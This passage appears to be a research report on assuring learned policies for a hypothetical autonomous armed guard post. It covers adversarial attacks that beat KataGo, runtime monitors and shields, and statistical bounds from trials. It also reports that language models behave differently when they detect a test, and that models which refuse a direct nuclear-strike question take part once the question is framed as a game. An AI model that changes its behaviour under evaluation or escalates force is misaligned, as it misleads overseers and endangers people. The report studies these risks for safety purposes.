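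Researchers froze the weights of the Go program KataGo and trained a second program, the adversary, to play against it. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read its weights, and it could make only legal moves. After 20.4 processor-days of training, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo, it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without lookahead. The researchers then blocked that attack with a handwritten rule and trained a new adversary, which found an unrelated weakness. It won all 1,048 games against the patched program without lookahead. When the patched program used 4,096 search steps to choose each move, enough to make it much stronger than any human, the new adversary still won 1,007 of 1,052 games. Training the new adversary took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

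Both adversaries play Go badly, and amateurs can beat them. KataGo's skill in ordinary games therefore did not predict how it would do against an opponent trained to exploit it. Human experts learned to use the second strategy without a computer's help. Researchers call it the cyclic attack, after the ring of stones involved, and *Adversarial policies in Go* lists five other programs that lose to it.

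Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already begun adding examples of the attack to the training data. The researchers themselves ran nine rounds in which the program learned to beat the latest adversary and a new adversary then learned to beat the program. They also built a Go program on a transformer, a different type of network, in case the old design was to blame. Newly trained adversaries beat all three. For the first two, the results were:

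| Defended program | Search steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on examples, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Trained on examples, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on examples, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |

The 91% came from an adversary that used a new, non-cyclic attack and was trained with 6% as much computing as the program it beat. The others used variants of the cyclic attack that look much alike to a human and are no harder to defend against. The nine-round program could beat all nine of the adversaries it had trained against, so it would have passed a test that used only known attacks. The defences did make new attacks harder to find, since *Beyond the Board* notes that these took more training than attacks on an undefended KataGo.

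In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone head start, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Shin won the deciding game with calm, territorial play, so the match is weak evidence on whether the cyclic attack still works. It does give a sense of how effective attacks on KataGo can be, because Shin needed a head start, while programs that lose to amateurs had beaten earlier versions of KataGo without one.

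Go is also an easy setting for the defender, because the simulator is exact, the attacker has few legal moves, and nobody can jam a sensor. The attacker could, however, query a copy of the program as often as necessary, which a navy would try hard to prevent. But secrecy offers only partial protection, because the cyclic attack also worked on programs that the adversary had never trained against.

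Testers could train an opponent that earns a reward whenever the guard post fires too early or warns too late. They could then report how much computing the opponent needed to succeed, which is one of the measures of robustness that Tseng and colleagues propose. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that needs less computing and searches for a varied set of difficult situations without training an opponent.

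### Hazards around the policy

All these searches look for failures in the policy. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes how a test team instead analyzed everything around the policy before learned agents flew the XQ-58A, a large uncrewed jet. The agents had trained in simulation by reinforcement learning, and their flight in July 2023 was the first by machine-learning agents on an uncrewed aircraft of that size class.

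The method, system-theoretic process analysis, starts with a diagram of who controls what and which information comes back. For every command, the team asks what would happen if it were missing, came when it shouldn't, came at the wrong time, lasted too long or stopped too soon. They then look for what could cause each of these. In this case they assumed that the network could do anything at any moment and asked whether the protections around it would be enough.

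The aircraft's computer kept each of the agent's commands within a fixed range and switched the agent off if speed or altitude went beyond set limits. The agent could also disable itself, and a remote pilot could disable it at any time. The analysis found gaps in these protections. The command limiter checked the size of each command but not combinations of commands, and it kept no record of earlier ones, so it couldn't stop a series of acceptable commands from causing a growing oscillation. The crew couldn't test the automatic cut-off without exceeding the real limits. The remote pilot had no direct sign of what the agent was doing, and the "autonomy mode" indicator did not always mean that the agent was in control.

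According to the U.S. Department of Defense guidebook, the team found 50 further safety-critical issues after the project had gone through its mandatory safety processes, and made 49 changes to the flight-test procedures as a result. This is good evidence that standard reviews can miss many safety problems when a network is flying. The team did not study how often the network would misbehave, so the numbers are not evidence about the network itself. The method gives no probabilities, and its results depend on the skill of the people who apply it, according to the guidebook. The finding about the limiter is the most relevant to the guard post, because a safety device that checks each shot separately, with no record of earlier warnings, cannot ensure that force is a last resort.

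*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) applied the same method to a hypothetical flight test on either a Learjet or the X-62A, a modified F-16 belonging to the U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School. Learned agents had by then begun to outperform humans in simulated dogfights, but in this test a neural network would only steer the aircraft into formation with another one. A safety pilot on board could take over at any time, and the network would switch off automatically if the aircraft left a restricted range of flight conditions. The other aircraft could at first be a computer simulation.

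The plan allows flights only by day, in clear weather and with no other traffic nearby except a camera aircraft. These precautions are sensible, but each removes a source of new inputs, so a policy could complete the whole programme without being tested in cloud, in darkness or near an unfamiliar aircraft.

### Language models in simulated crises

A language model can also act as a decision policy if it reads a description of a situation and picks an option. Researchers have tested this mostly in invented crises, where the model responds in text and isn't connected to a weapon. The results are evidence about the advice a model might give a commander. They don't measure how a system like the guard post behaves, since it turns sensor readings into action within seconds.

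This work goes back at least to 2024, when Shrivastava and colleagues measured how inconsistent models' decisions were in simulated military crises. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites their study. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) found that frontier models reasoned in sophisticated ways in simulated nuclear crises. But a model that reasons well can still escalate, and using force only as a last resort requires restraint.

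*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tests whether the language of a prompt changes the level of pressure a model chooses in a simulated conflict. Nine models play one of two fictional countries competing for a resource. In each round, both sides choose a level from 0 to 10. Levels up to 5 are diplomatic or economic, 6 to 8 are conventional military operations, 9 is publicly arming nuclear weapons, and 10 is launching them. Only one country has nuclear weapons. The researchers kept the earlier rounds the same and changed only the prompt's language, so any difference in the tenth round had to come from the language. Such a difference would matter for a constraint on force, because translating an order should not change whether it is lawful to shoot.

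Launching in this game destroys the other country and wins, so a model that launches may be reckless or may be playing to win. Several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game.

A model may behave differently when it detects a test. It might escalate freely because nothing is at stake, or show unusual restraint because someone seems to be grading it. Either way, the results describe its behaviour on inputs that look like tests, and real use is a distribution shift away from those inputs. Testers can make scenarios resemble real message traffic, or present the same decision as a game, an exercise and a live event and compare the answers. Matching answers give some reassurance, but a model that detects that all three are tests would also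 answer consistently.

Recognition in this sense does not require intention or language. A guard-post policy trained on both simulated and real images could learn to treat computer-generated water as a cue. If training penalized early shots only in the simulator, the policy might hold fire only there.

### When the search finds nothing

A violation that recurs on replay shows that the policy can break the constraint in that simulator. When a search finds no violation, the policy may obey the constraint, or the search may have stopped too soon or become stuck where the score is flat. More computing helps with both of those problems. It doesn't help if the search can't generate the situations that would cause a violation, as may happen when a falsifier can vary a boat's speed between runs but not during one.

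Testers also cannot turn an unsuccessful search into a failure rate. The optimiser selects scenarios that look dangerous, so 10,000 runs without a violation are not a representative sample of the conditions the policy will meet in the harbour. To estimate a rate, testers need trials drawn from the conditions of use by a known sampling method. Still, runs without a violation are better evidence if the search has already found planted faults, or faults in earlier versions of the same policy, than if it has never found anything.

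A search can miss violations because the simulator differs from the field. Suppose the simulated crews always respond to a warning in exactly 12 seconds. A policy that warns boats when they are 14 seconds from the line will pass every test in which the boats hold a steady speed. A real crew that needs 15 seconds will cross the line, but no search in that simulator could find this case, because every simulated crew responds in 12. The search can also report false violations, which depend on an unrealistic sensor glitch or a turn that no real boat could make.

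Engineers can measure part of the gap by running the same scenarios in the simulator and on the water. If real boats finish up to 15 m closer to the line than the simulator predicts, testers could require a simulated score of at least +15 m instead of zero. The policy scores 2v metres against a boat moving at a steady speed v, so it would now fail against every such boat slower than 7.5 m/s, and the developers would have to make the post warn earlier. The correction is reliable only for encounters like the ones tested both ways. The encounters that matter most are also hard to stage. A navy can hire crews to drive at the post with its gun unloaded, but crews who know this may not react to a warning as a frightened fishing crew would.

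## What a number of successful trials can establish

Unlike a search, random trials can show how often the guard post breaks the last-resort constraint. Testers present it with boats drawn at random from the traffic it will face and count the violations, ideally finding none.

### Zero violations in n trials

Let p be the unknown probability that the post violates the last-resort constraint in one encounter. If encounters are independent and p never changes, the probability of n encounters in a row without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p makes a long clean run unlikely. Testers therefore find the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time, and rule out anything larger:

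(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a policy commits no violations in n independent encounters, the 95% upper confidence bound on its violation rate is about 3/n, where 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up. After 3,000 clean encounters, the bound is about 0.1%. A bound of one in a million takes about 3 million clean encounters. If ten boats a day approach a harbour where the policy is being tested, 3,000 encounters take 300 days and 3 million take more than 800 years.

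The 5% gives the bound its "95% confidence". *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that this means a clean run would have had at most a 5% chance of happening if the true rate were above the bound. It is easy to misread this as a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound, but that claim would require an opinion about p from before the trials.

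The same reasoning works when some trials fail. In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) give the general rule that, after k violations, the bound is the largest violation probability p at which k or fewer violations would still have a 5% chance. One violation in 3,000 encounters raises the bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%. Developers will probably want to retrain the policy after a violation, but the retrained policy is a different function, so its count starts again at zero. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) make this point about software repairs, which can introduce new faults, and see no way to gain confidence in a repair except another long run without failures.

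The error rate per shot can also be high even when the bound per encounter is low. If the post fires in one encounter in 1,000, then 3,000 encounters include about three shots. If all three were justified, the formula with n = 3 shows only that fewer than 63% of the post's shots are unjustified.

Reviewers also have to recognise violations, which for the last-resort constraint means judging whether a crew would have turned. If they miss half of all violations, the bound after 3,000 apparently clean encounters is 0.2%. Trials may also not be independent. If 300 hired crews each make ten identical approaches, the result is closer to 300 trials than to 3,000. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, study what testers can still claim when one trial's result may depend on the last.

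### Butler and Finelli's argument

Butler and Finelli made the classic argument that testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Their example is a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which allows about one failure per 10 billion hours. Waiting for one failure would take more than a million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

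They also reject two shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the falling failure rate. For one experimental program, the trend implied that developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The other is to take the majority vote of three separately written programs. If each fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two of them will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Three guard-post networks trained on the same log of boats would probably fail together on cases missing from the log.

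Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs in use but that testers can run quickly. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, testing to their target takes 16 days. The guard post is a little like this. If a simulated encounter takes a tenth of a second, 3 million take about 83 hours. The resulting bound covers violations against simulated boats.

A weapon may not need to meet aviation's standard. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because simpler and safer designs can leave their users more exposed to the enemy. But even a 0.1% violation rate would allow 365 violations a year if 100 posts each met ten boats a day. Littlewood and Strigini also show that an observer who starts with no opinion and sees a system run for some period without failure should give even odds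 that it will run as long again without failure. After 300 days without a violation at the harbour, that observer should give even odds of a violation within the next 300.

### Rare-event simulation

One reply to Butler and Finelli is that testers need not wait for rare events. In importance sampling, they make dangerous encounters more common in the simulator than in the harbour and correct for this when they count. Each encounter x gets a weight:

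w(x) = probability of x in the harbour / probability of x in the simulator

Suppose one crew in 1,000 speeds up after a warning, and the simulator raises this to one in two. Each encounter with a crew that speeds up is given a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If 10,000 runs produce 100 violations, all by crews who speed up, their weights add up to 0.2 of a violation, and the estimated rate is 0.002%. In 10,000 ordinary runs, testers would most likely have seen no violations.

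In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) tested a complete self-driving system in a simulated highway scenario and found that an adaptive form of importance sampling was 2 to 20 times faster than plain sampling. The gain can be smaller. Dietrich and colleagues tested a simulated drone that violated its height limits in about 1.37% of flights. After a million runs, importance sampling gave an upper bound of 1.38% on the violation rate, and plain counting gave 1.43%.

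*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) describes a related method, subset simulation, which splits a rare failure into a chain of more frequent events. Testers could take the tenth of runs that come closest to a violation, generate similar runs, and repeat the process with the new runs. Six steps reach events with a probability of one in a million, and each step needs only enough runs to estimate a probability of one in ten.

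These methods are good at measuring failures that the simulator produces, but they help less when it produces none. Applying Dietrich and colleagues' formula to 3,000 runs without a violation, half of them drawn from encounters thought to be dangerous, gives a 95% bound of about 0.57%, nearly six times the bound from plain counting. This is partly because fewer runs are left for ordinary encounters, where a violation could also occur.

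Calculating the weights also requires the probability of each encounter in real use. O'Kelly and colleagues assumed a distribution of standard traffic behaviour. A harbour authority's logs could provide such a distribution for fishing boats, but not for attackers.

### Evidence from before the trials

The other reply is that testers rarely start from nothing. They may have proofs about the network, or a simple safety mechanism that they understand well. Zhao and colleagues show how to count such evidence without overstating it. An assessor says only how sure they are, before any trials, that the violation rate is at most some goal g. Call this confidence θ. The method then considers every set of beliefs that fits the statement and uses the least favourable one, which puts all the remaining doubt on a rate just above p, the bound to be shown. After n clean trials, the assessor's confidence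 in the bound is at least:

θ(1 − g)ⁿ / ( θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ )

If the assessor is 90% sure beforehand that the guard post's violation rate is at most one in 100,000, about 755 clean encounters are enough for 95% confidence in a bound of 0.1%, instead of 3,000. An assessor who is only 10% sure needs about 5,200. Zhao and colleagues give the example of showing that a self-driving car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. The classical method requires 275 million miles without a death. An assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million, and one who is 10% sure needs 476 million.

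No number of failure-free trials can support a bound below g in this method, so the strongest claims still have to come from the earlier evidence. Littlewood and Strigini likewise found that, to show a median time to failure of a million hours with only 1,000 hours of testing, an observer essentially has to believe that figure at the start. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), writing from Britain's defence laboratory, argues more hopefully that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though this is unlikely to be practical in all cases.

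For the guard post, the 90% might rest on the barrier proof, which assumes that no boat exceeds 20 m/s. If the assessor has overlooked faster boats, successful trials against slower ones will not reveal the mistake.

An operator can also gather evidence gradually. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work by Bishop and colleagues on staged deployment, in which a small early deployment limits the risk while safe operation builds confidence for a larger one. A navy might start with one post in one harbour, although even that could harm real people.

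### Encounters of an untested kind

All these bounds assume that the trials resemble real use. Suppose instead that 2% of real encounters are of a kind that the trials never included, such as half-submerged boats, and that nobody knows how the policy handles them. It might violate the constraint every time. For the other 98%, the bound from 3,000 clean trials still holds, so the guaranteed bound for all encounters is:

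0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 100% ≈ 2.1%

More trials on familiar inputs shrink only the first term, so they can never bring the bound below 2%. With 3 million such trials, it is still just over 2%.

Trials of the kind of encounter missing from the tests are far more useful. Sixty clean encounters with half-submerged boats would bound the violation rate for those boats at about 4.9%. This would cut their contribution to the overall bound from 2% to about 0.1%, and the overall bound would fall to about 0.2%. The combined confidence would be at least 90% instead of 95%, because either of the two bounds could be wrong. But testers can only stage encounters they have thought of. A detector that flags new inputs during use might catch some of the others.

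The 2% is itself an assumption. If attackers learn that half-submerged boats confuse the post, the share could rise quickly.

Sometimes an assessor has reason to think that the new conditions are no worse than the old. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death and then moves to another. If the assessor is 99% sure that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, the car needs about 19 million miles there without a death. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than in the first city, because the assessor's strong initial belief in the car applied only to the first city.

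*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives a similar example of a car that moves from winter to summer driving. If the assessor is 90% sure that the car does no worse in summer, 1,000 successful winter trials replace only about 120 summer trials, and further winter trials add less and less.

### Reweighting the trials

When the mix of encounters in use differs from the mix in the test, but the test included every kind, testers can use importance weights again. Each trial's weight is now its probability in use divided by its probability in the test.

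The armed patrol vehicle went from a test range with nine soldiers for every bystander to a town with the opposite mix. On the range, it made 20 mistakes in 1,000 encounters with bystanders and 9 mistakes in 9,000 encounters with soldiers, a raw error rate of 0.29%. Bystanders are nine times as common in the town as on the range, so each mistake about a bystander gets a weight of 9. Soldiers are one-ninth as common, so each mistake about a soldier gets a weight of 1/9. The weighted total is 181 mistakes in 10,000 encounters, or 1.81%, which is the right rate for the town.

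The method fails if a kind of encounter has zero probability in the test. There are then no trials of that kind to reweight, and calculating their weight would mean dividing by zero. *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) states that importance sampling requires the test to give a non-zero probability to every scenario that can occur in use and lead to an accident. In the example of the half-submerged boats, reweighting can at most adjust the 0.1% figure for the other 98% of encounters.

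A very small probability also makes the estimate unreliable. If one of 3,000 test boats was half-submerged and 2% of real ones are, that single trial has a weight of 60, and the estimate for all such boats depends on its outcome. Reweighting also assumes that only the mix has changed. If crews in the new harbour respond to warnings more slowly, old trials with the same boats and speeds give the wrong answer at any weight.

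### Bounds that hold for a range of distributions

If nobody knows the mix of inputs a weapon will meet in use, testers can ask for a distributionally robust bound, which holds for every distribution within a chosen distance (the radius) of the test data.

*Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (Pourahmadi, Boomsma and Pinson, 2026) uses the Wasserstein distance, which is based on moving probability to turn one distribution into another. Each move is measured by the amount of probability times how far it goes, and the distance is the smallest possible total over all the moves. If half the boats speed up from 10 to 14 m/s and the rest stay the same, the distance between the old and new speed distributions is 0.5 × 4 = 2 m/s.

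Suppose a tenth of the test boats travelled at 18 m/s, none went faster, and the policy fails only against boats travelling at 23 m/s or more. A radius of 0.1 m/s allows boat speeds to change by 0.1 m/s on average. That is enough to raise 2% of the boats from 18 to 23 m/s, so the bound on the failure rate is 2%. With a radius of 0.5 m/s, the bound is 10%.

Other distances give different protection. Total variation is the largest difference between an event's probabilities under two distributions. A radius of 2% adds at most two percentage points to the violation rate, which is how the half-submerged boats raised the bound. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of use from testing is infinite if use includes anything that was impossible in the test, so a bound based on it does not cover untested kinds of input, whatever the radius.

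The guarantee holds only if the true distribution lies within the radius. Pourahmadi and colleagues, who trained policies to schedule power plants and allocate staff, treat the radius as a setting for the user to tune. Their robust policies were more conservative when test conditions matched the training data, but lowered total costs by up to 76.5% compared with ordinary learning when conditions differed.

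For a weapon, past data cannot determine the radius, which is how much change the certificate should cover, because they do not show how different the next harbour will be. Developers have an obvious reason to prefer a small radius, so the choice is better left to the authority that approves the weapon, with advice from people who know where it will go. Even they may struggle to measure a new hull shape and a change in speed on the same scale.

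### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction puts a margin of error around a model's predictions without assuming anything about how the model works. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (Huang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) sets out the procedure. Suppose a network at the guard post predicts how many seconds each crew will take to turn after a warning. Engineers collect 99 encounters not used in training, called calibration data. For each encounter, they compute a score, here the gap between the predicted and actual times. They sort the scores and take the 90th smallest, which might be 4 seconds. For the next crew, they predict a range of 4 seconds either side of the network's estimate. This range has at least a 90% probability of containing the true time.

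The proof starts by including the new encounter's score, which makes 100 scores in all. If the new score is equally likely to hold any rank among the 100, it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case it is no larger than the margin.

This requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the order of the encounters would not change their joint probability. Exchangeability is slightly weaker than independence, but a new type of boat or a change of season breaks it. An attacker who studies the post and picks an unexpected response also breaks it.

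Even when exchangeability holds, the 90% is an average over all encounters. Suppose nine crews in ten understand the language of the warning, and the range is right for 95% of them. The range could be right for only 45% of the other crews and still be right for 90% overall, since 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. An officer watching a crew that does not understand the warning therefore cannot rely on the 90% for that crew.

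### Switching policies under changed conditions

A newer form of the method drops exchangeability. After each prediction the system learns whether the true value fell within the margin q, and adjusts:

new q = q + η(miss − α)

Here miss is 1 if the value fell outside the margin and 0 if not, α is the target miss rate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.1, one miss widens the margin by as much as nine hits narrow it, so over time about one prediction in ten misses, for any sequence of data. The guarantee no longer covers any single step. If η is a tenth of the largest possible score, the proven upper bound on the miss rate is 21% over 100 steps and about 11% over 1,000.

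Huang and colleagues used this margin to switch between two driving policies in a simulator. One was trained for speed and the other only to avoid collisions. A network predicted how close the nearest car would soon be, and when the prediction plus the margin looked too dangerous, the cautious policy took over. They trained everything at 20 to 30 m/s and then allowed higher speeds. Each run ended at a collision or after 40 seconds, and the average lengths were:

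| Policy | 20–30 m/s | 20–40 m/s | 20–50 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for speed | 33.6 s | 19.4 s | 13.3 s |
| Trained with the margin as an extra input | 32.2 s | 25.0 s | 20.1 s |
| Switches when the margin is large | 38.7 s | 37.8 s | 34.9 s |

The switching policy was much safer but slower, averaging about 24 m/s against 29 to 36 m/s for the policy trained for speed. The policy that received the margin as an input never learned to use it as well. Huang and colleagues suggest that it saw only small margins in training and so did not learn how to respond to large ones.

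Another experiment applied switching to a four-legged robot, which slowed down when its camera was likely to lose track of its position. The margin met its 80% target even at speed settings well outside the training data, but the experiment included only three runs of each path.

The guarantee requires a cautious policy that lowers the error rate if it runs for long enough. It also requires prompt feedback on each prediction, which the guard post gets when it warns a crew but not when it fires.

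### Too few violations to calibrate on

Researchers have since applied conformal methods to guardrails that block harmful actions by language-model agents, such as sending private data to a stranger. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) studies guardrails in which a second model, the judge, scores how likely an action is to break a rule. The guardrail blocks every action that scores above a threshold, which is set using labelled violations so that the guardrail misses no more than a chosen share of violations.

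Ray tested 23 judges on 132 short instructions, of which 35 counted as violations. Only half of the violations, 17 or 18, were available for calibration at a time. With a 5% limit on missed violations, the procedure blocked everything for every judge.

The number of calibration examples limits how low a miss rate a threshold can guarantee. With n calibration violations, a new violation has a 1/(n + 1) chance of scoring lower than all of them. For n = 18 that chance is 5.3%, so even a threshold at the lowest score seen would exceed a 5% limit on missed violations. Meeting that limit takes at least 19 examples. When Ray relaxed the limit to 10%, one of the better judges missed 1% of violations but still blocked 78% of the harmless instructions.

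A similar guardrail on the guard post's gun would block shots that look unjustified. To guarantee that it misses no more than 0.1% of unjustified shots, engineers would need at least 999 labelled examples of them. With fewer, the guardrail could meet the guarantee only by blocking every shot. A falsifier could generate thousands of examples in a simulator, but those are not exchangeable with the unjustified shots that would occur in the harbour, so the guarantee would not apply there.

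## Monitoring the policy in use and falling back

Engineers can examine a policy with proofs and trials before it goes into use, and they can also add a runtime monitor, a small verified program that checks each decision during use. The policy, which nobody has fully verified, proposes an action, and the monitor tests that action against the constraint before it reaches the gun. If the action fails the test, a simpler behaviour called the fallback takes over.

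*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how such a system saved an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a tight turn over Arizona in 2016. In this case the unverified controller was the human pilot. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft radioed three times for the student to recover. During the third call, the automatic ground-collision system rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

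The monitor does not depend on how the policy reaches its decisions, so a proof about the monitor and the fallback still holds after the policy is retrained, whereas a count of clean trials has to start again. The guidebook from the U.S. Department of Defense describes the monitor as a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomy and warns that working out a safety boundary with many dimensions, and checking it in real time, is a significant challenge.

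### The Simplex switch

The plainest design, called Simplex, switches completely from the policy to the fallback. Its decision rule is:

use u if F(x, u) is in S; otherwise use the fallback

Here x is the current state, u is the proposed action, F is a model that gives the next state, and S is a set of safe states. Engineers have to prove that every state in S satisfies the constraint and that the fallback never leads out of S. A system that starts in S then stays there under any policy, because at each step either the monitor has confirmed that the next state is in S or the fallback keeps it there.

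For the guard post, S can come from the barrier calculation, which requires an unwarned boat to be at least 340 m away. If the policy chooses "hold" when an unwarned boat is at 355 m, the boat could be at 335 m a second later, so the monitor replaces "hold" with the fallback, "warn". At 365 m, the monitor allows "hold". The monitor also blocks "fire" until the warning has run for 12 seconds. Both checks can be written in a few lines of code that an inspector can read.

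The set S is harder to find for a more complicated system. Damare, Roy and colleagues prove the fallback safe with a barrier certificate, then automatically derive the switching condition from the certificate. Another approach is to simulate the fallback from each next state and check that it ends somewhere safe. The F-16 system does this by comparing the predicted path of its recovery manoeuvre with a map of the terrain.

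Hobbs and colleagues explain that even the fallback can be an unverified network if the monitor checks each of the fallback's plans in simulation. The monitor keeps the last plan that passed and uses it if the next one fails. This works well for an aircraft, whose path depends mostly on physics, but at the guard post a plan would have to pass for every speed the crew might choose.

The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the policy. If it returns control as soon as the policy's proposals pass again, the post may alternate between policy and fallback every second. A latched switch keeps the fallback in control until a separate condition holds, such as the boat having left or a person having reviewed the problem.

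### Shields built from temporal-logic rules

A monitor needs memory when a constraint depends on earlier events. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a rule against choosing a certain action in three consecutive steps. A monitor can enforce this rule only if it stores the actions from the previous two steps.

A shield is a monitor that a program builds from such a rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) applied the idea to learned policies. The program combines the rule with a simplified model of the surroundings and treats the result as a game in which the surroundings always make the worst possible move. It works backwards from violations of the rule to find the winning set W, which contains every position from which some choice of actions can keep to the rule indefinitely. The shield then allows an action only if every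 position that could follow is in W. Otherwise, it substitutes an action that meets this condition.

The version of the last-resort rule that depends only on past steps gives a small shield. For each boat, the shield runs one clock from the start of the warning and another from the last failed attempt to disable the boat. It allows "fire" only while both clocks are within the rule's time windows.

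Certification requires proof that the program computes W correctly and that the simplified model includes everything the surroundings can do. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* identifies the need for such a model as the method's main drawback, and argues that it is unavoidable whenever the permitted actions depend on the surroundings. For example, the game does not include a boat launching a fast craft from behind its hull, so the shield's guarantee does not cover that move.

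*Follow the STARs* (2025) describes shields as minimally interfering, meaning they override a policy only when it would otherwise be certain to break the rule. This suits developers who want the policy to make most of the decisions. But at the guard post, such a shield would delay the override until the last moment when a warning could still succeed, leaving no margin if the boat is closer than the sensors indicate.

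### Barrier filters

A switch is abrupt, and for aiming or steering a small correction is often enough. A barrier filter finds the permitted command that is closest to the policy's own:

choose u to minimise (u − u_policy)², subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh

Here h is a barrier function, which is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of the safe region. Its rate of change under the command u is dh/dt, and γ is a constant the engineers choose. The closer the system gets to the edge, the more slowly the condition lets it approach.

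Suppose a ferry pier stands beside the channel and the gun must never point at it. Let h be the angle between the gun and the pier, in degrees, and let γ be 0.5 per second. If the policy commands a turn towards the pier at 10 degrees per second, the filter allows it at an angle of 30 degrees, where the limit, γh, is 15 degrees per second. At 10 degrees the filter cuts the speed to 5 degrees per second, and at 2 degrees it cuts it to 1. The angle after t seconds is at least h(0)e^(−0.5t), which never reaches zero.

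Engineers must prove that the condition keeps the system inside the safe set and that the hardware can satisfy the condition from every state in the set. For example, a gun turning at 20 degrees per second that can slow by 10 degrees per second each second will turn another 20 degrees before it stops. If h does not account for this momentum, the filter may command a stop that the motor cannot deliver.

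A filter can adjust actions that vary by degree, such as the speed of a turn. A weapon either fires or doesn't, so the decision to fire still needs a switch or a shield.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology made the first proposal of this kind for lethal force, called the ethical governor. According to Dennis and Fisher, it is also generally regarded as the first implementation of explicit ethical reasoning in a machine. The 2009 prototype ran on a simulated drone armed with a machine gun, missiles and 500-pound bombs. The drone's controller selected every enemy target it identified for attack, and the governor could block each attack.

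The governor first turned sensor readings and mission data into logical statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark". It compared these with a list of prohibitions taken from the law of war and the rules of engagement, and blocked the attack if any matched. If none matched, it checked whether an order required the attack, and blocked the attack if no order did.

The governor considered collateral damage last. It searched for a combination of weapon and release position likely to destroy the target with the least harm to others. A table listed how much collateral damage was acceptable at each of five levels of military need. At the second level, for instance, it allowed low damage but not medium.

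In one scenario, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counts as cultural property. In another, a convoy had stopped near a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a bomb release position that would spare both buildings, although the blast might kill the people in the taxi.

Under the governor, lethal force was not a last resort. The search began with the most effective weapon and moved to a weaker one only if the expected damage was too high or no release position was lawful. A last-resort rule would begin with a warning. The governor ruled out attacks on enemies who had surrendered, but it did not check whether a lesser measure would stop the others. That is understandable in a design based on the law of war, which contains no agreed duty to make that check.

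The more common criticism is that the governor relies on correct perception. The funeral scenario, for example, tested whether the governor applied its rule about cemeteries, but not whether a drone could recognise a cemetery.

Arkin's design attached a degree of certainty to each identification, and its governor blocked attacks on targets when that certainty was below a set threshold. The drone could then manoeuvre to get a better view. This works only if certainty drops when the object is unfamiliar. If a network labelled a fishing boat as an attack craft with 99% certainty, the identification would pass most thresholds.

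*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* adds that designers must choose a governor's rules in advance, so the governor will handle unforeseen situations badly. It also doubts that any known governor can judge proportionality, meaning whether the harm is excessive relative to the military gain. Whoever fills in Arkin's table has to make that judgement.

### Enforcing written rules on a robot

In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) enforced nine rules on a care robot for patients with diabetes. Each rule has a default followed by exceptions, and the last exception that applies takes priority. For example, if a patient stops exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute. If the patient has done too few repetitions, it offers encouragement instead. If it has already offered encouragement, it asks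 what the patient wants. If the exercise has caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

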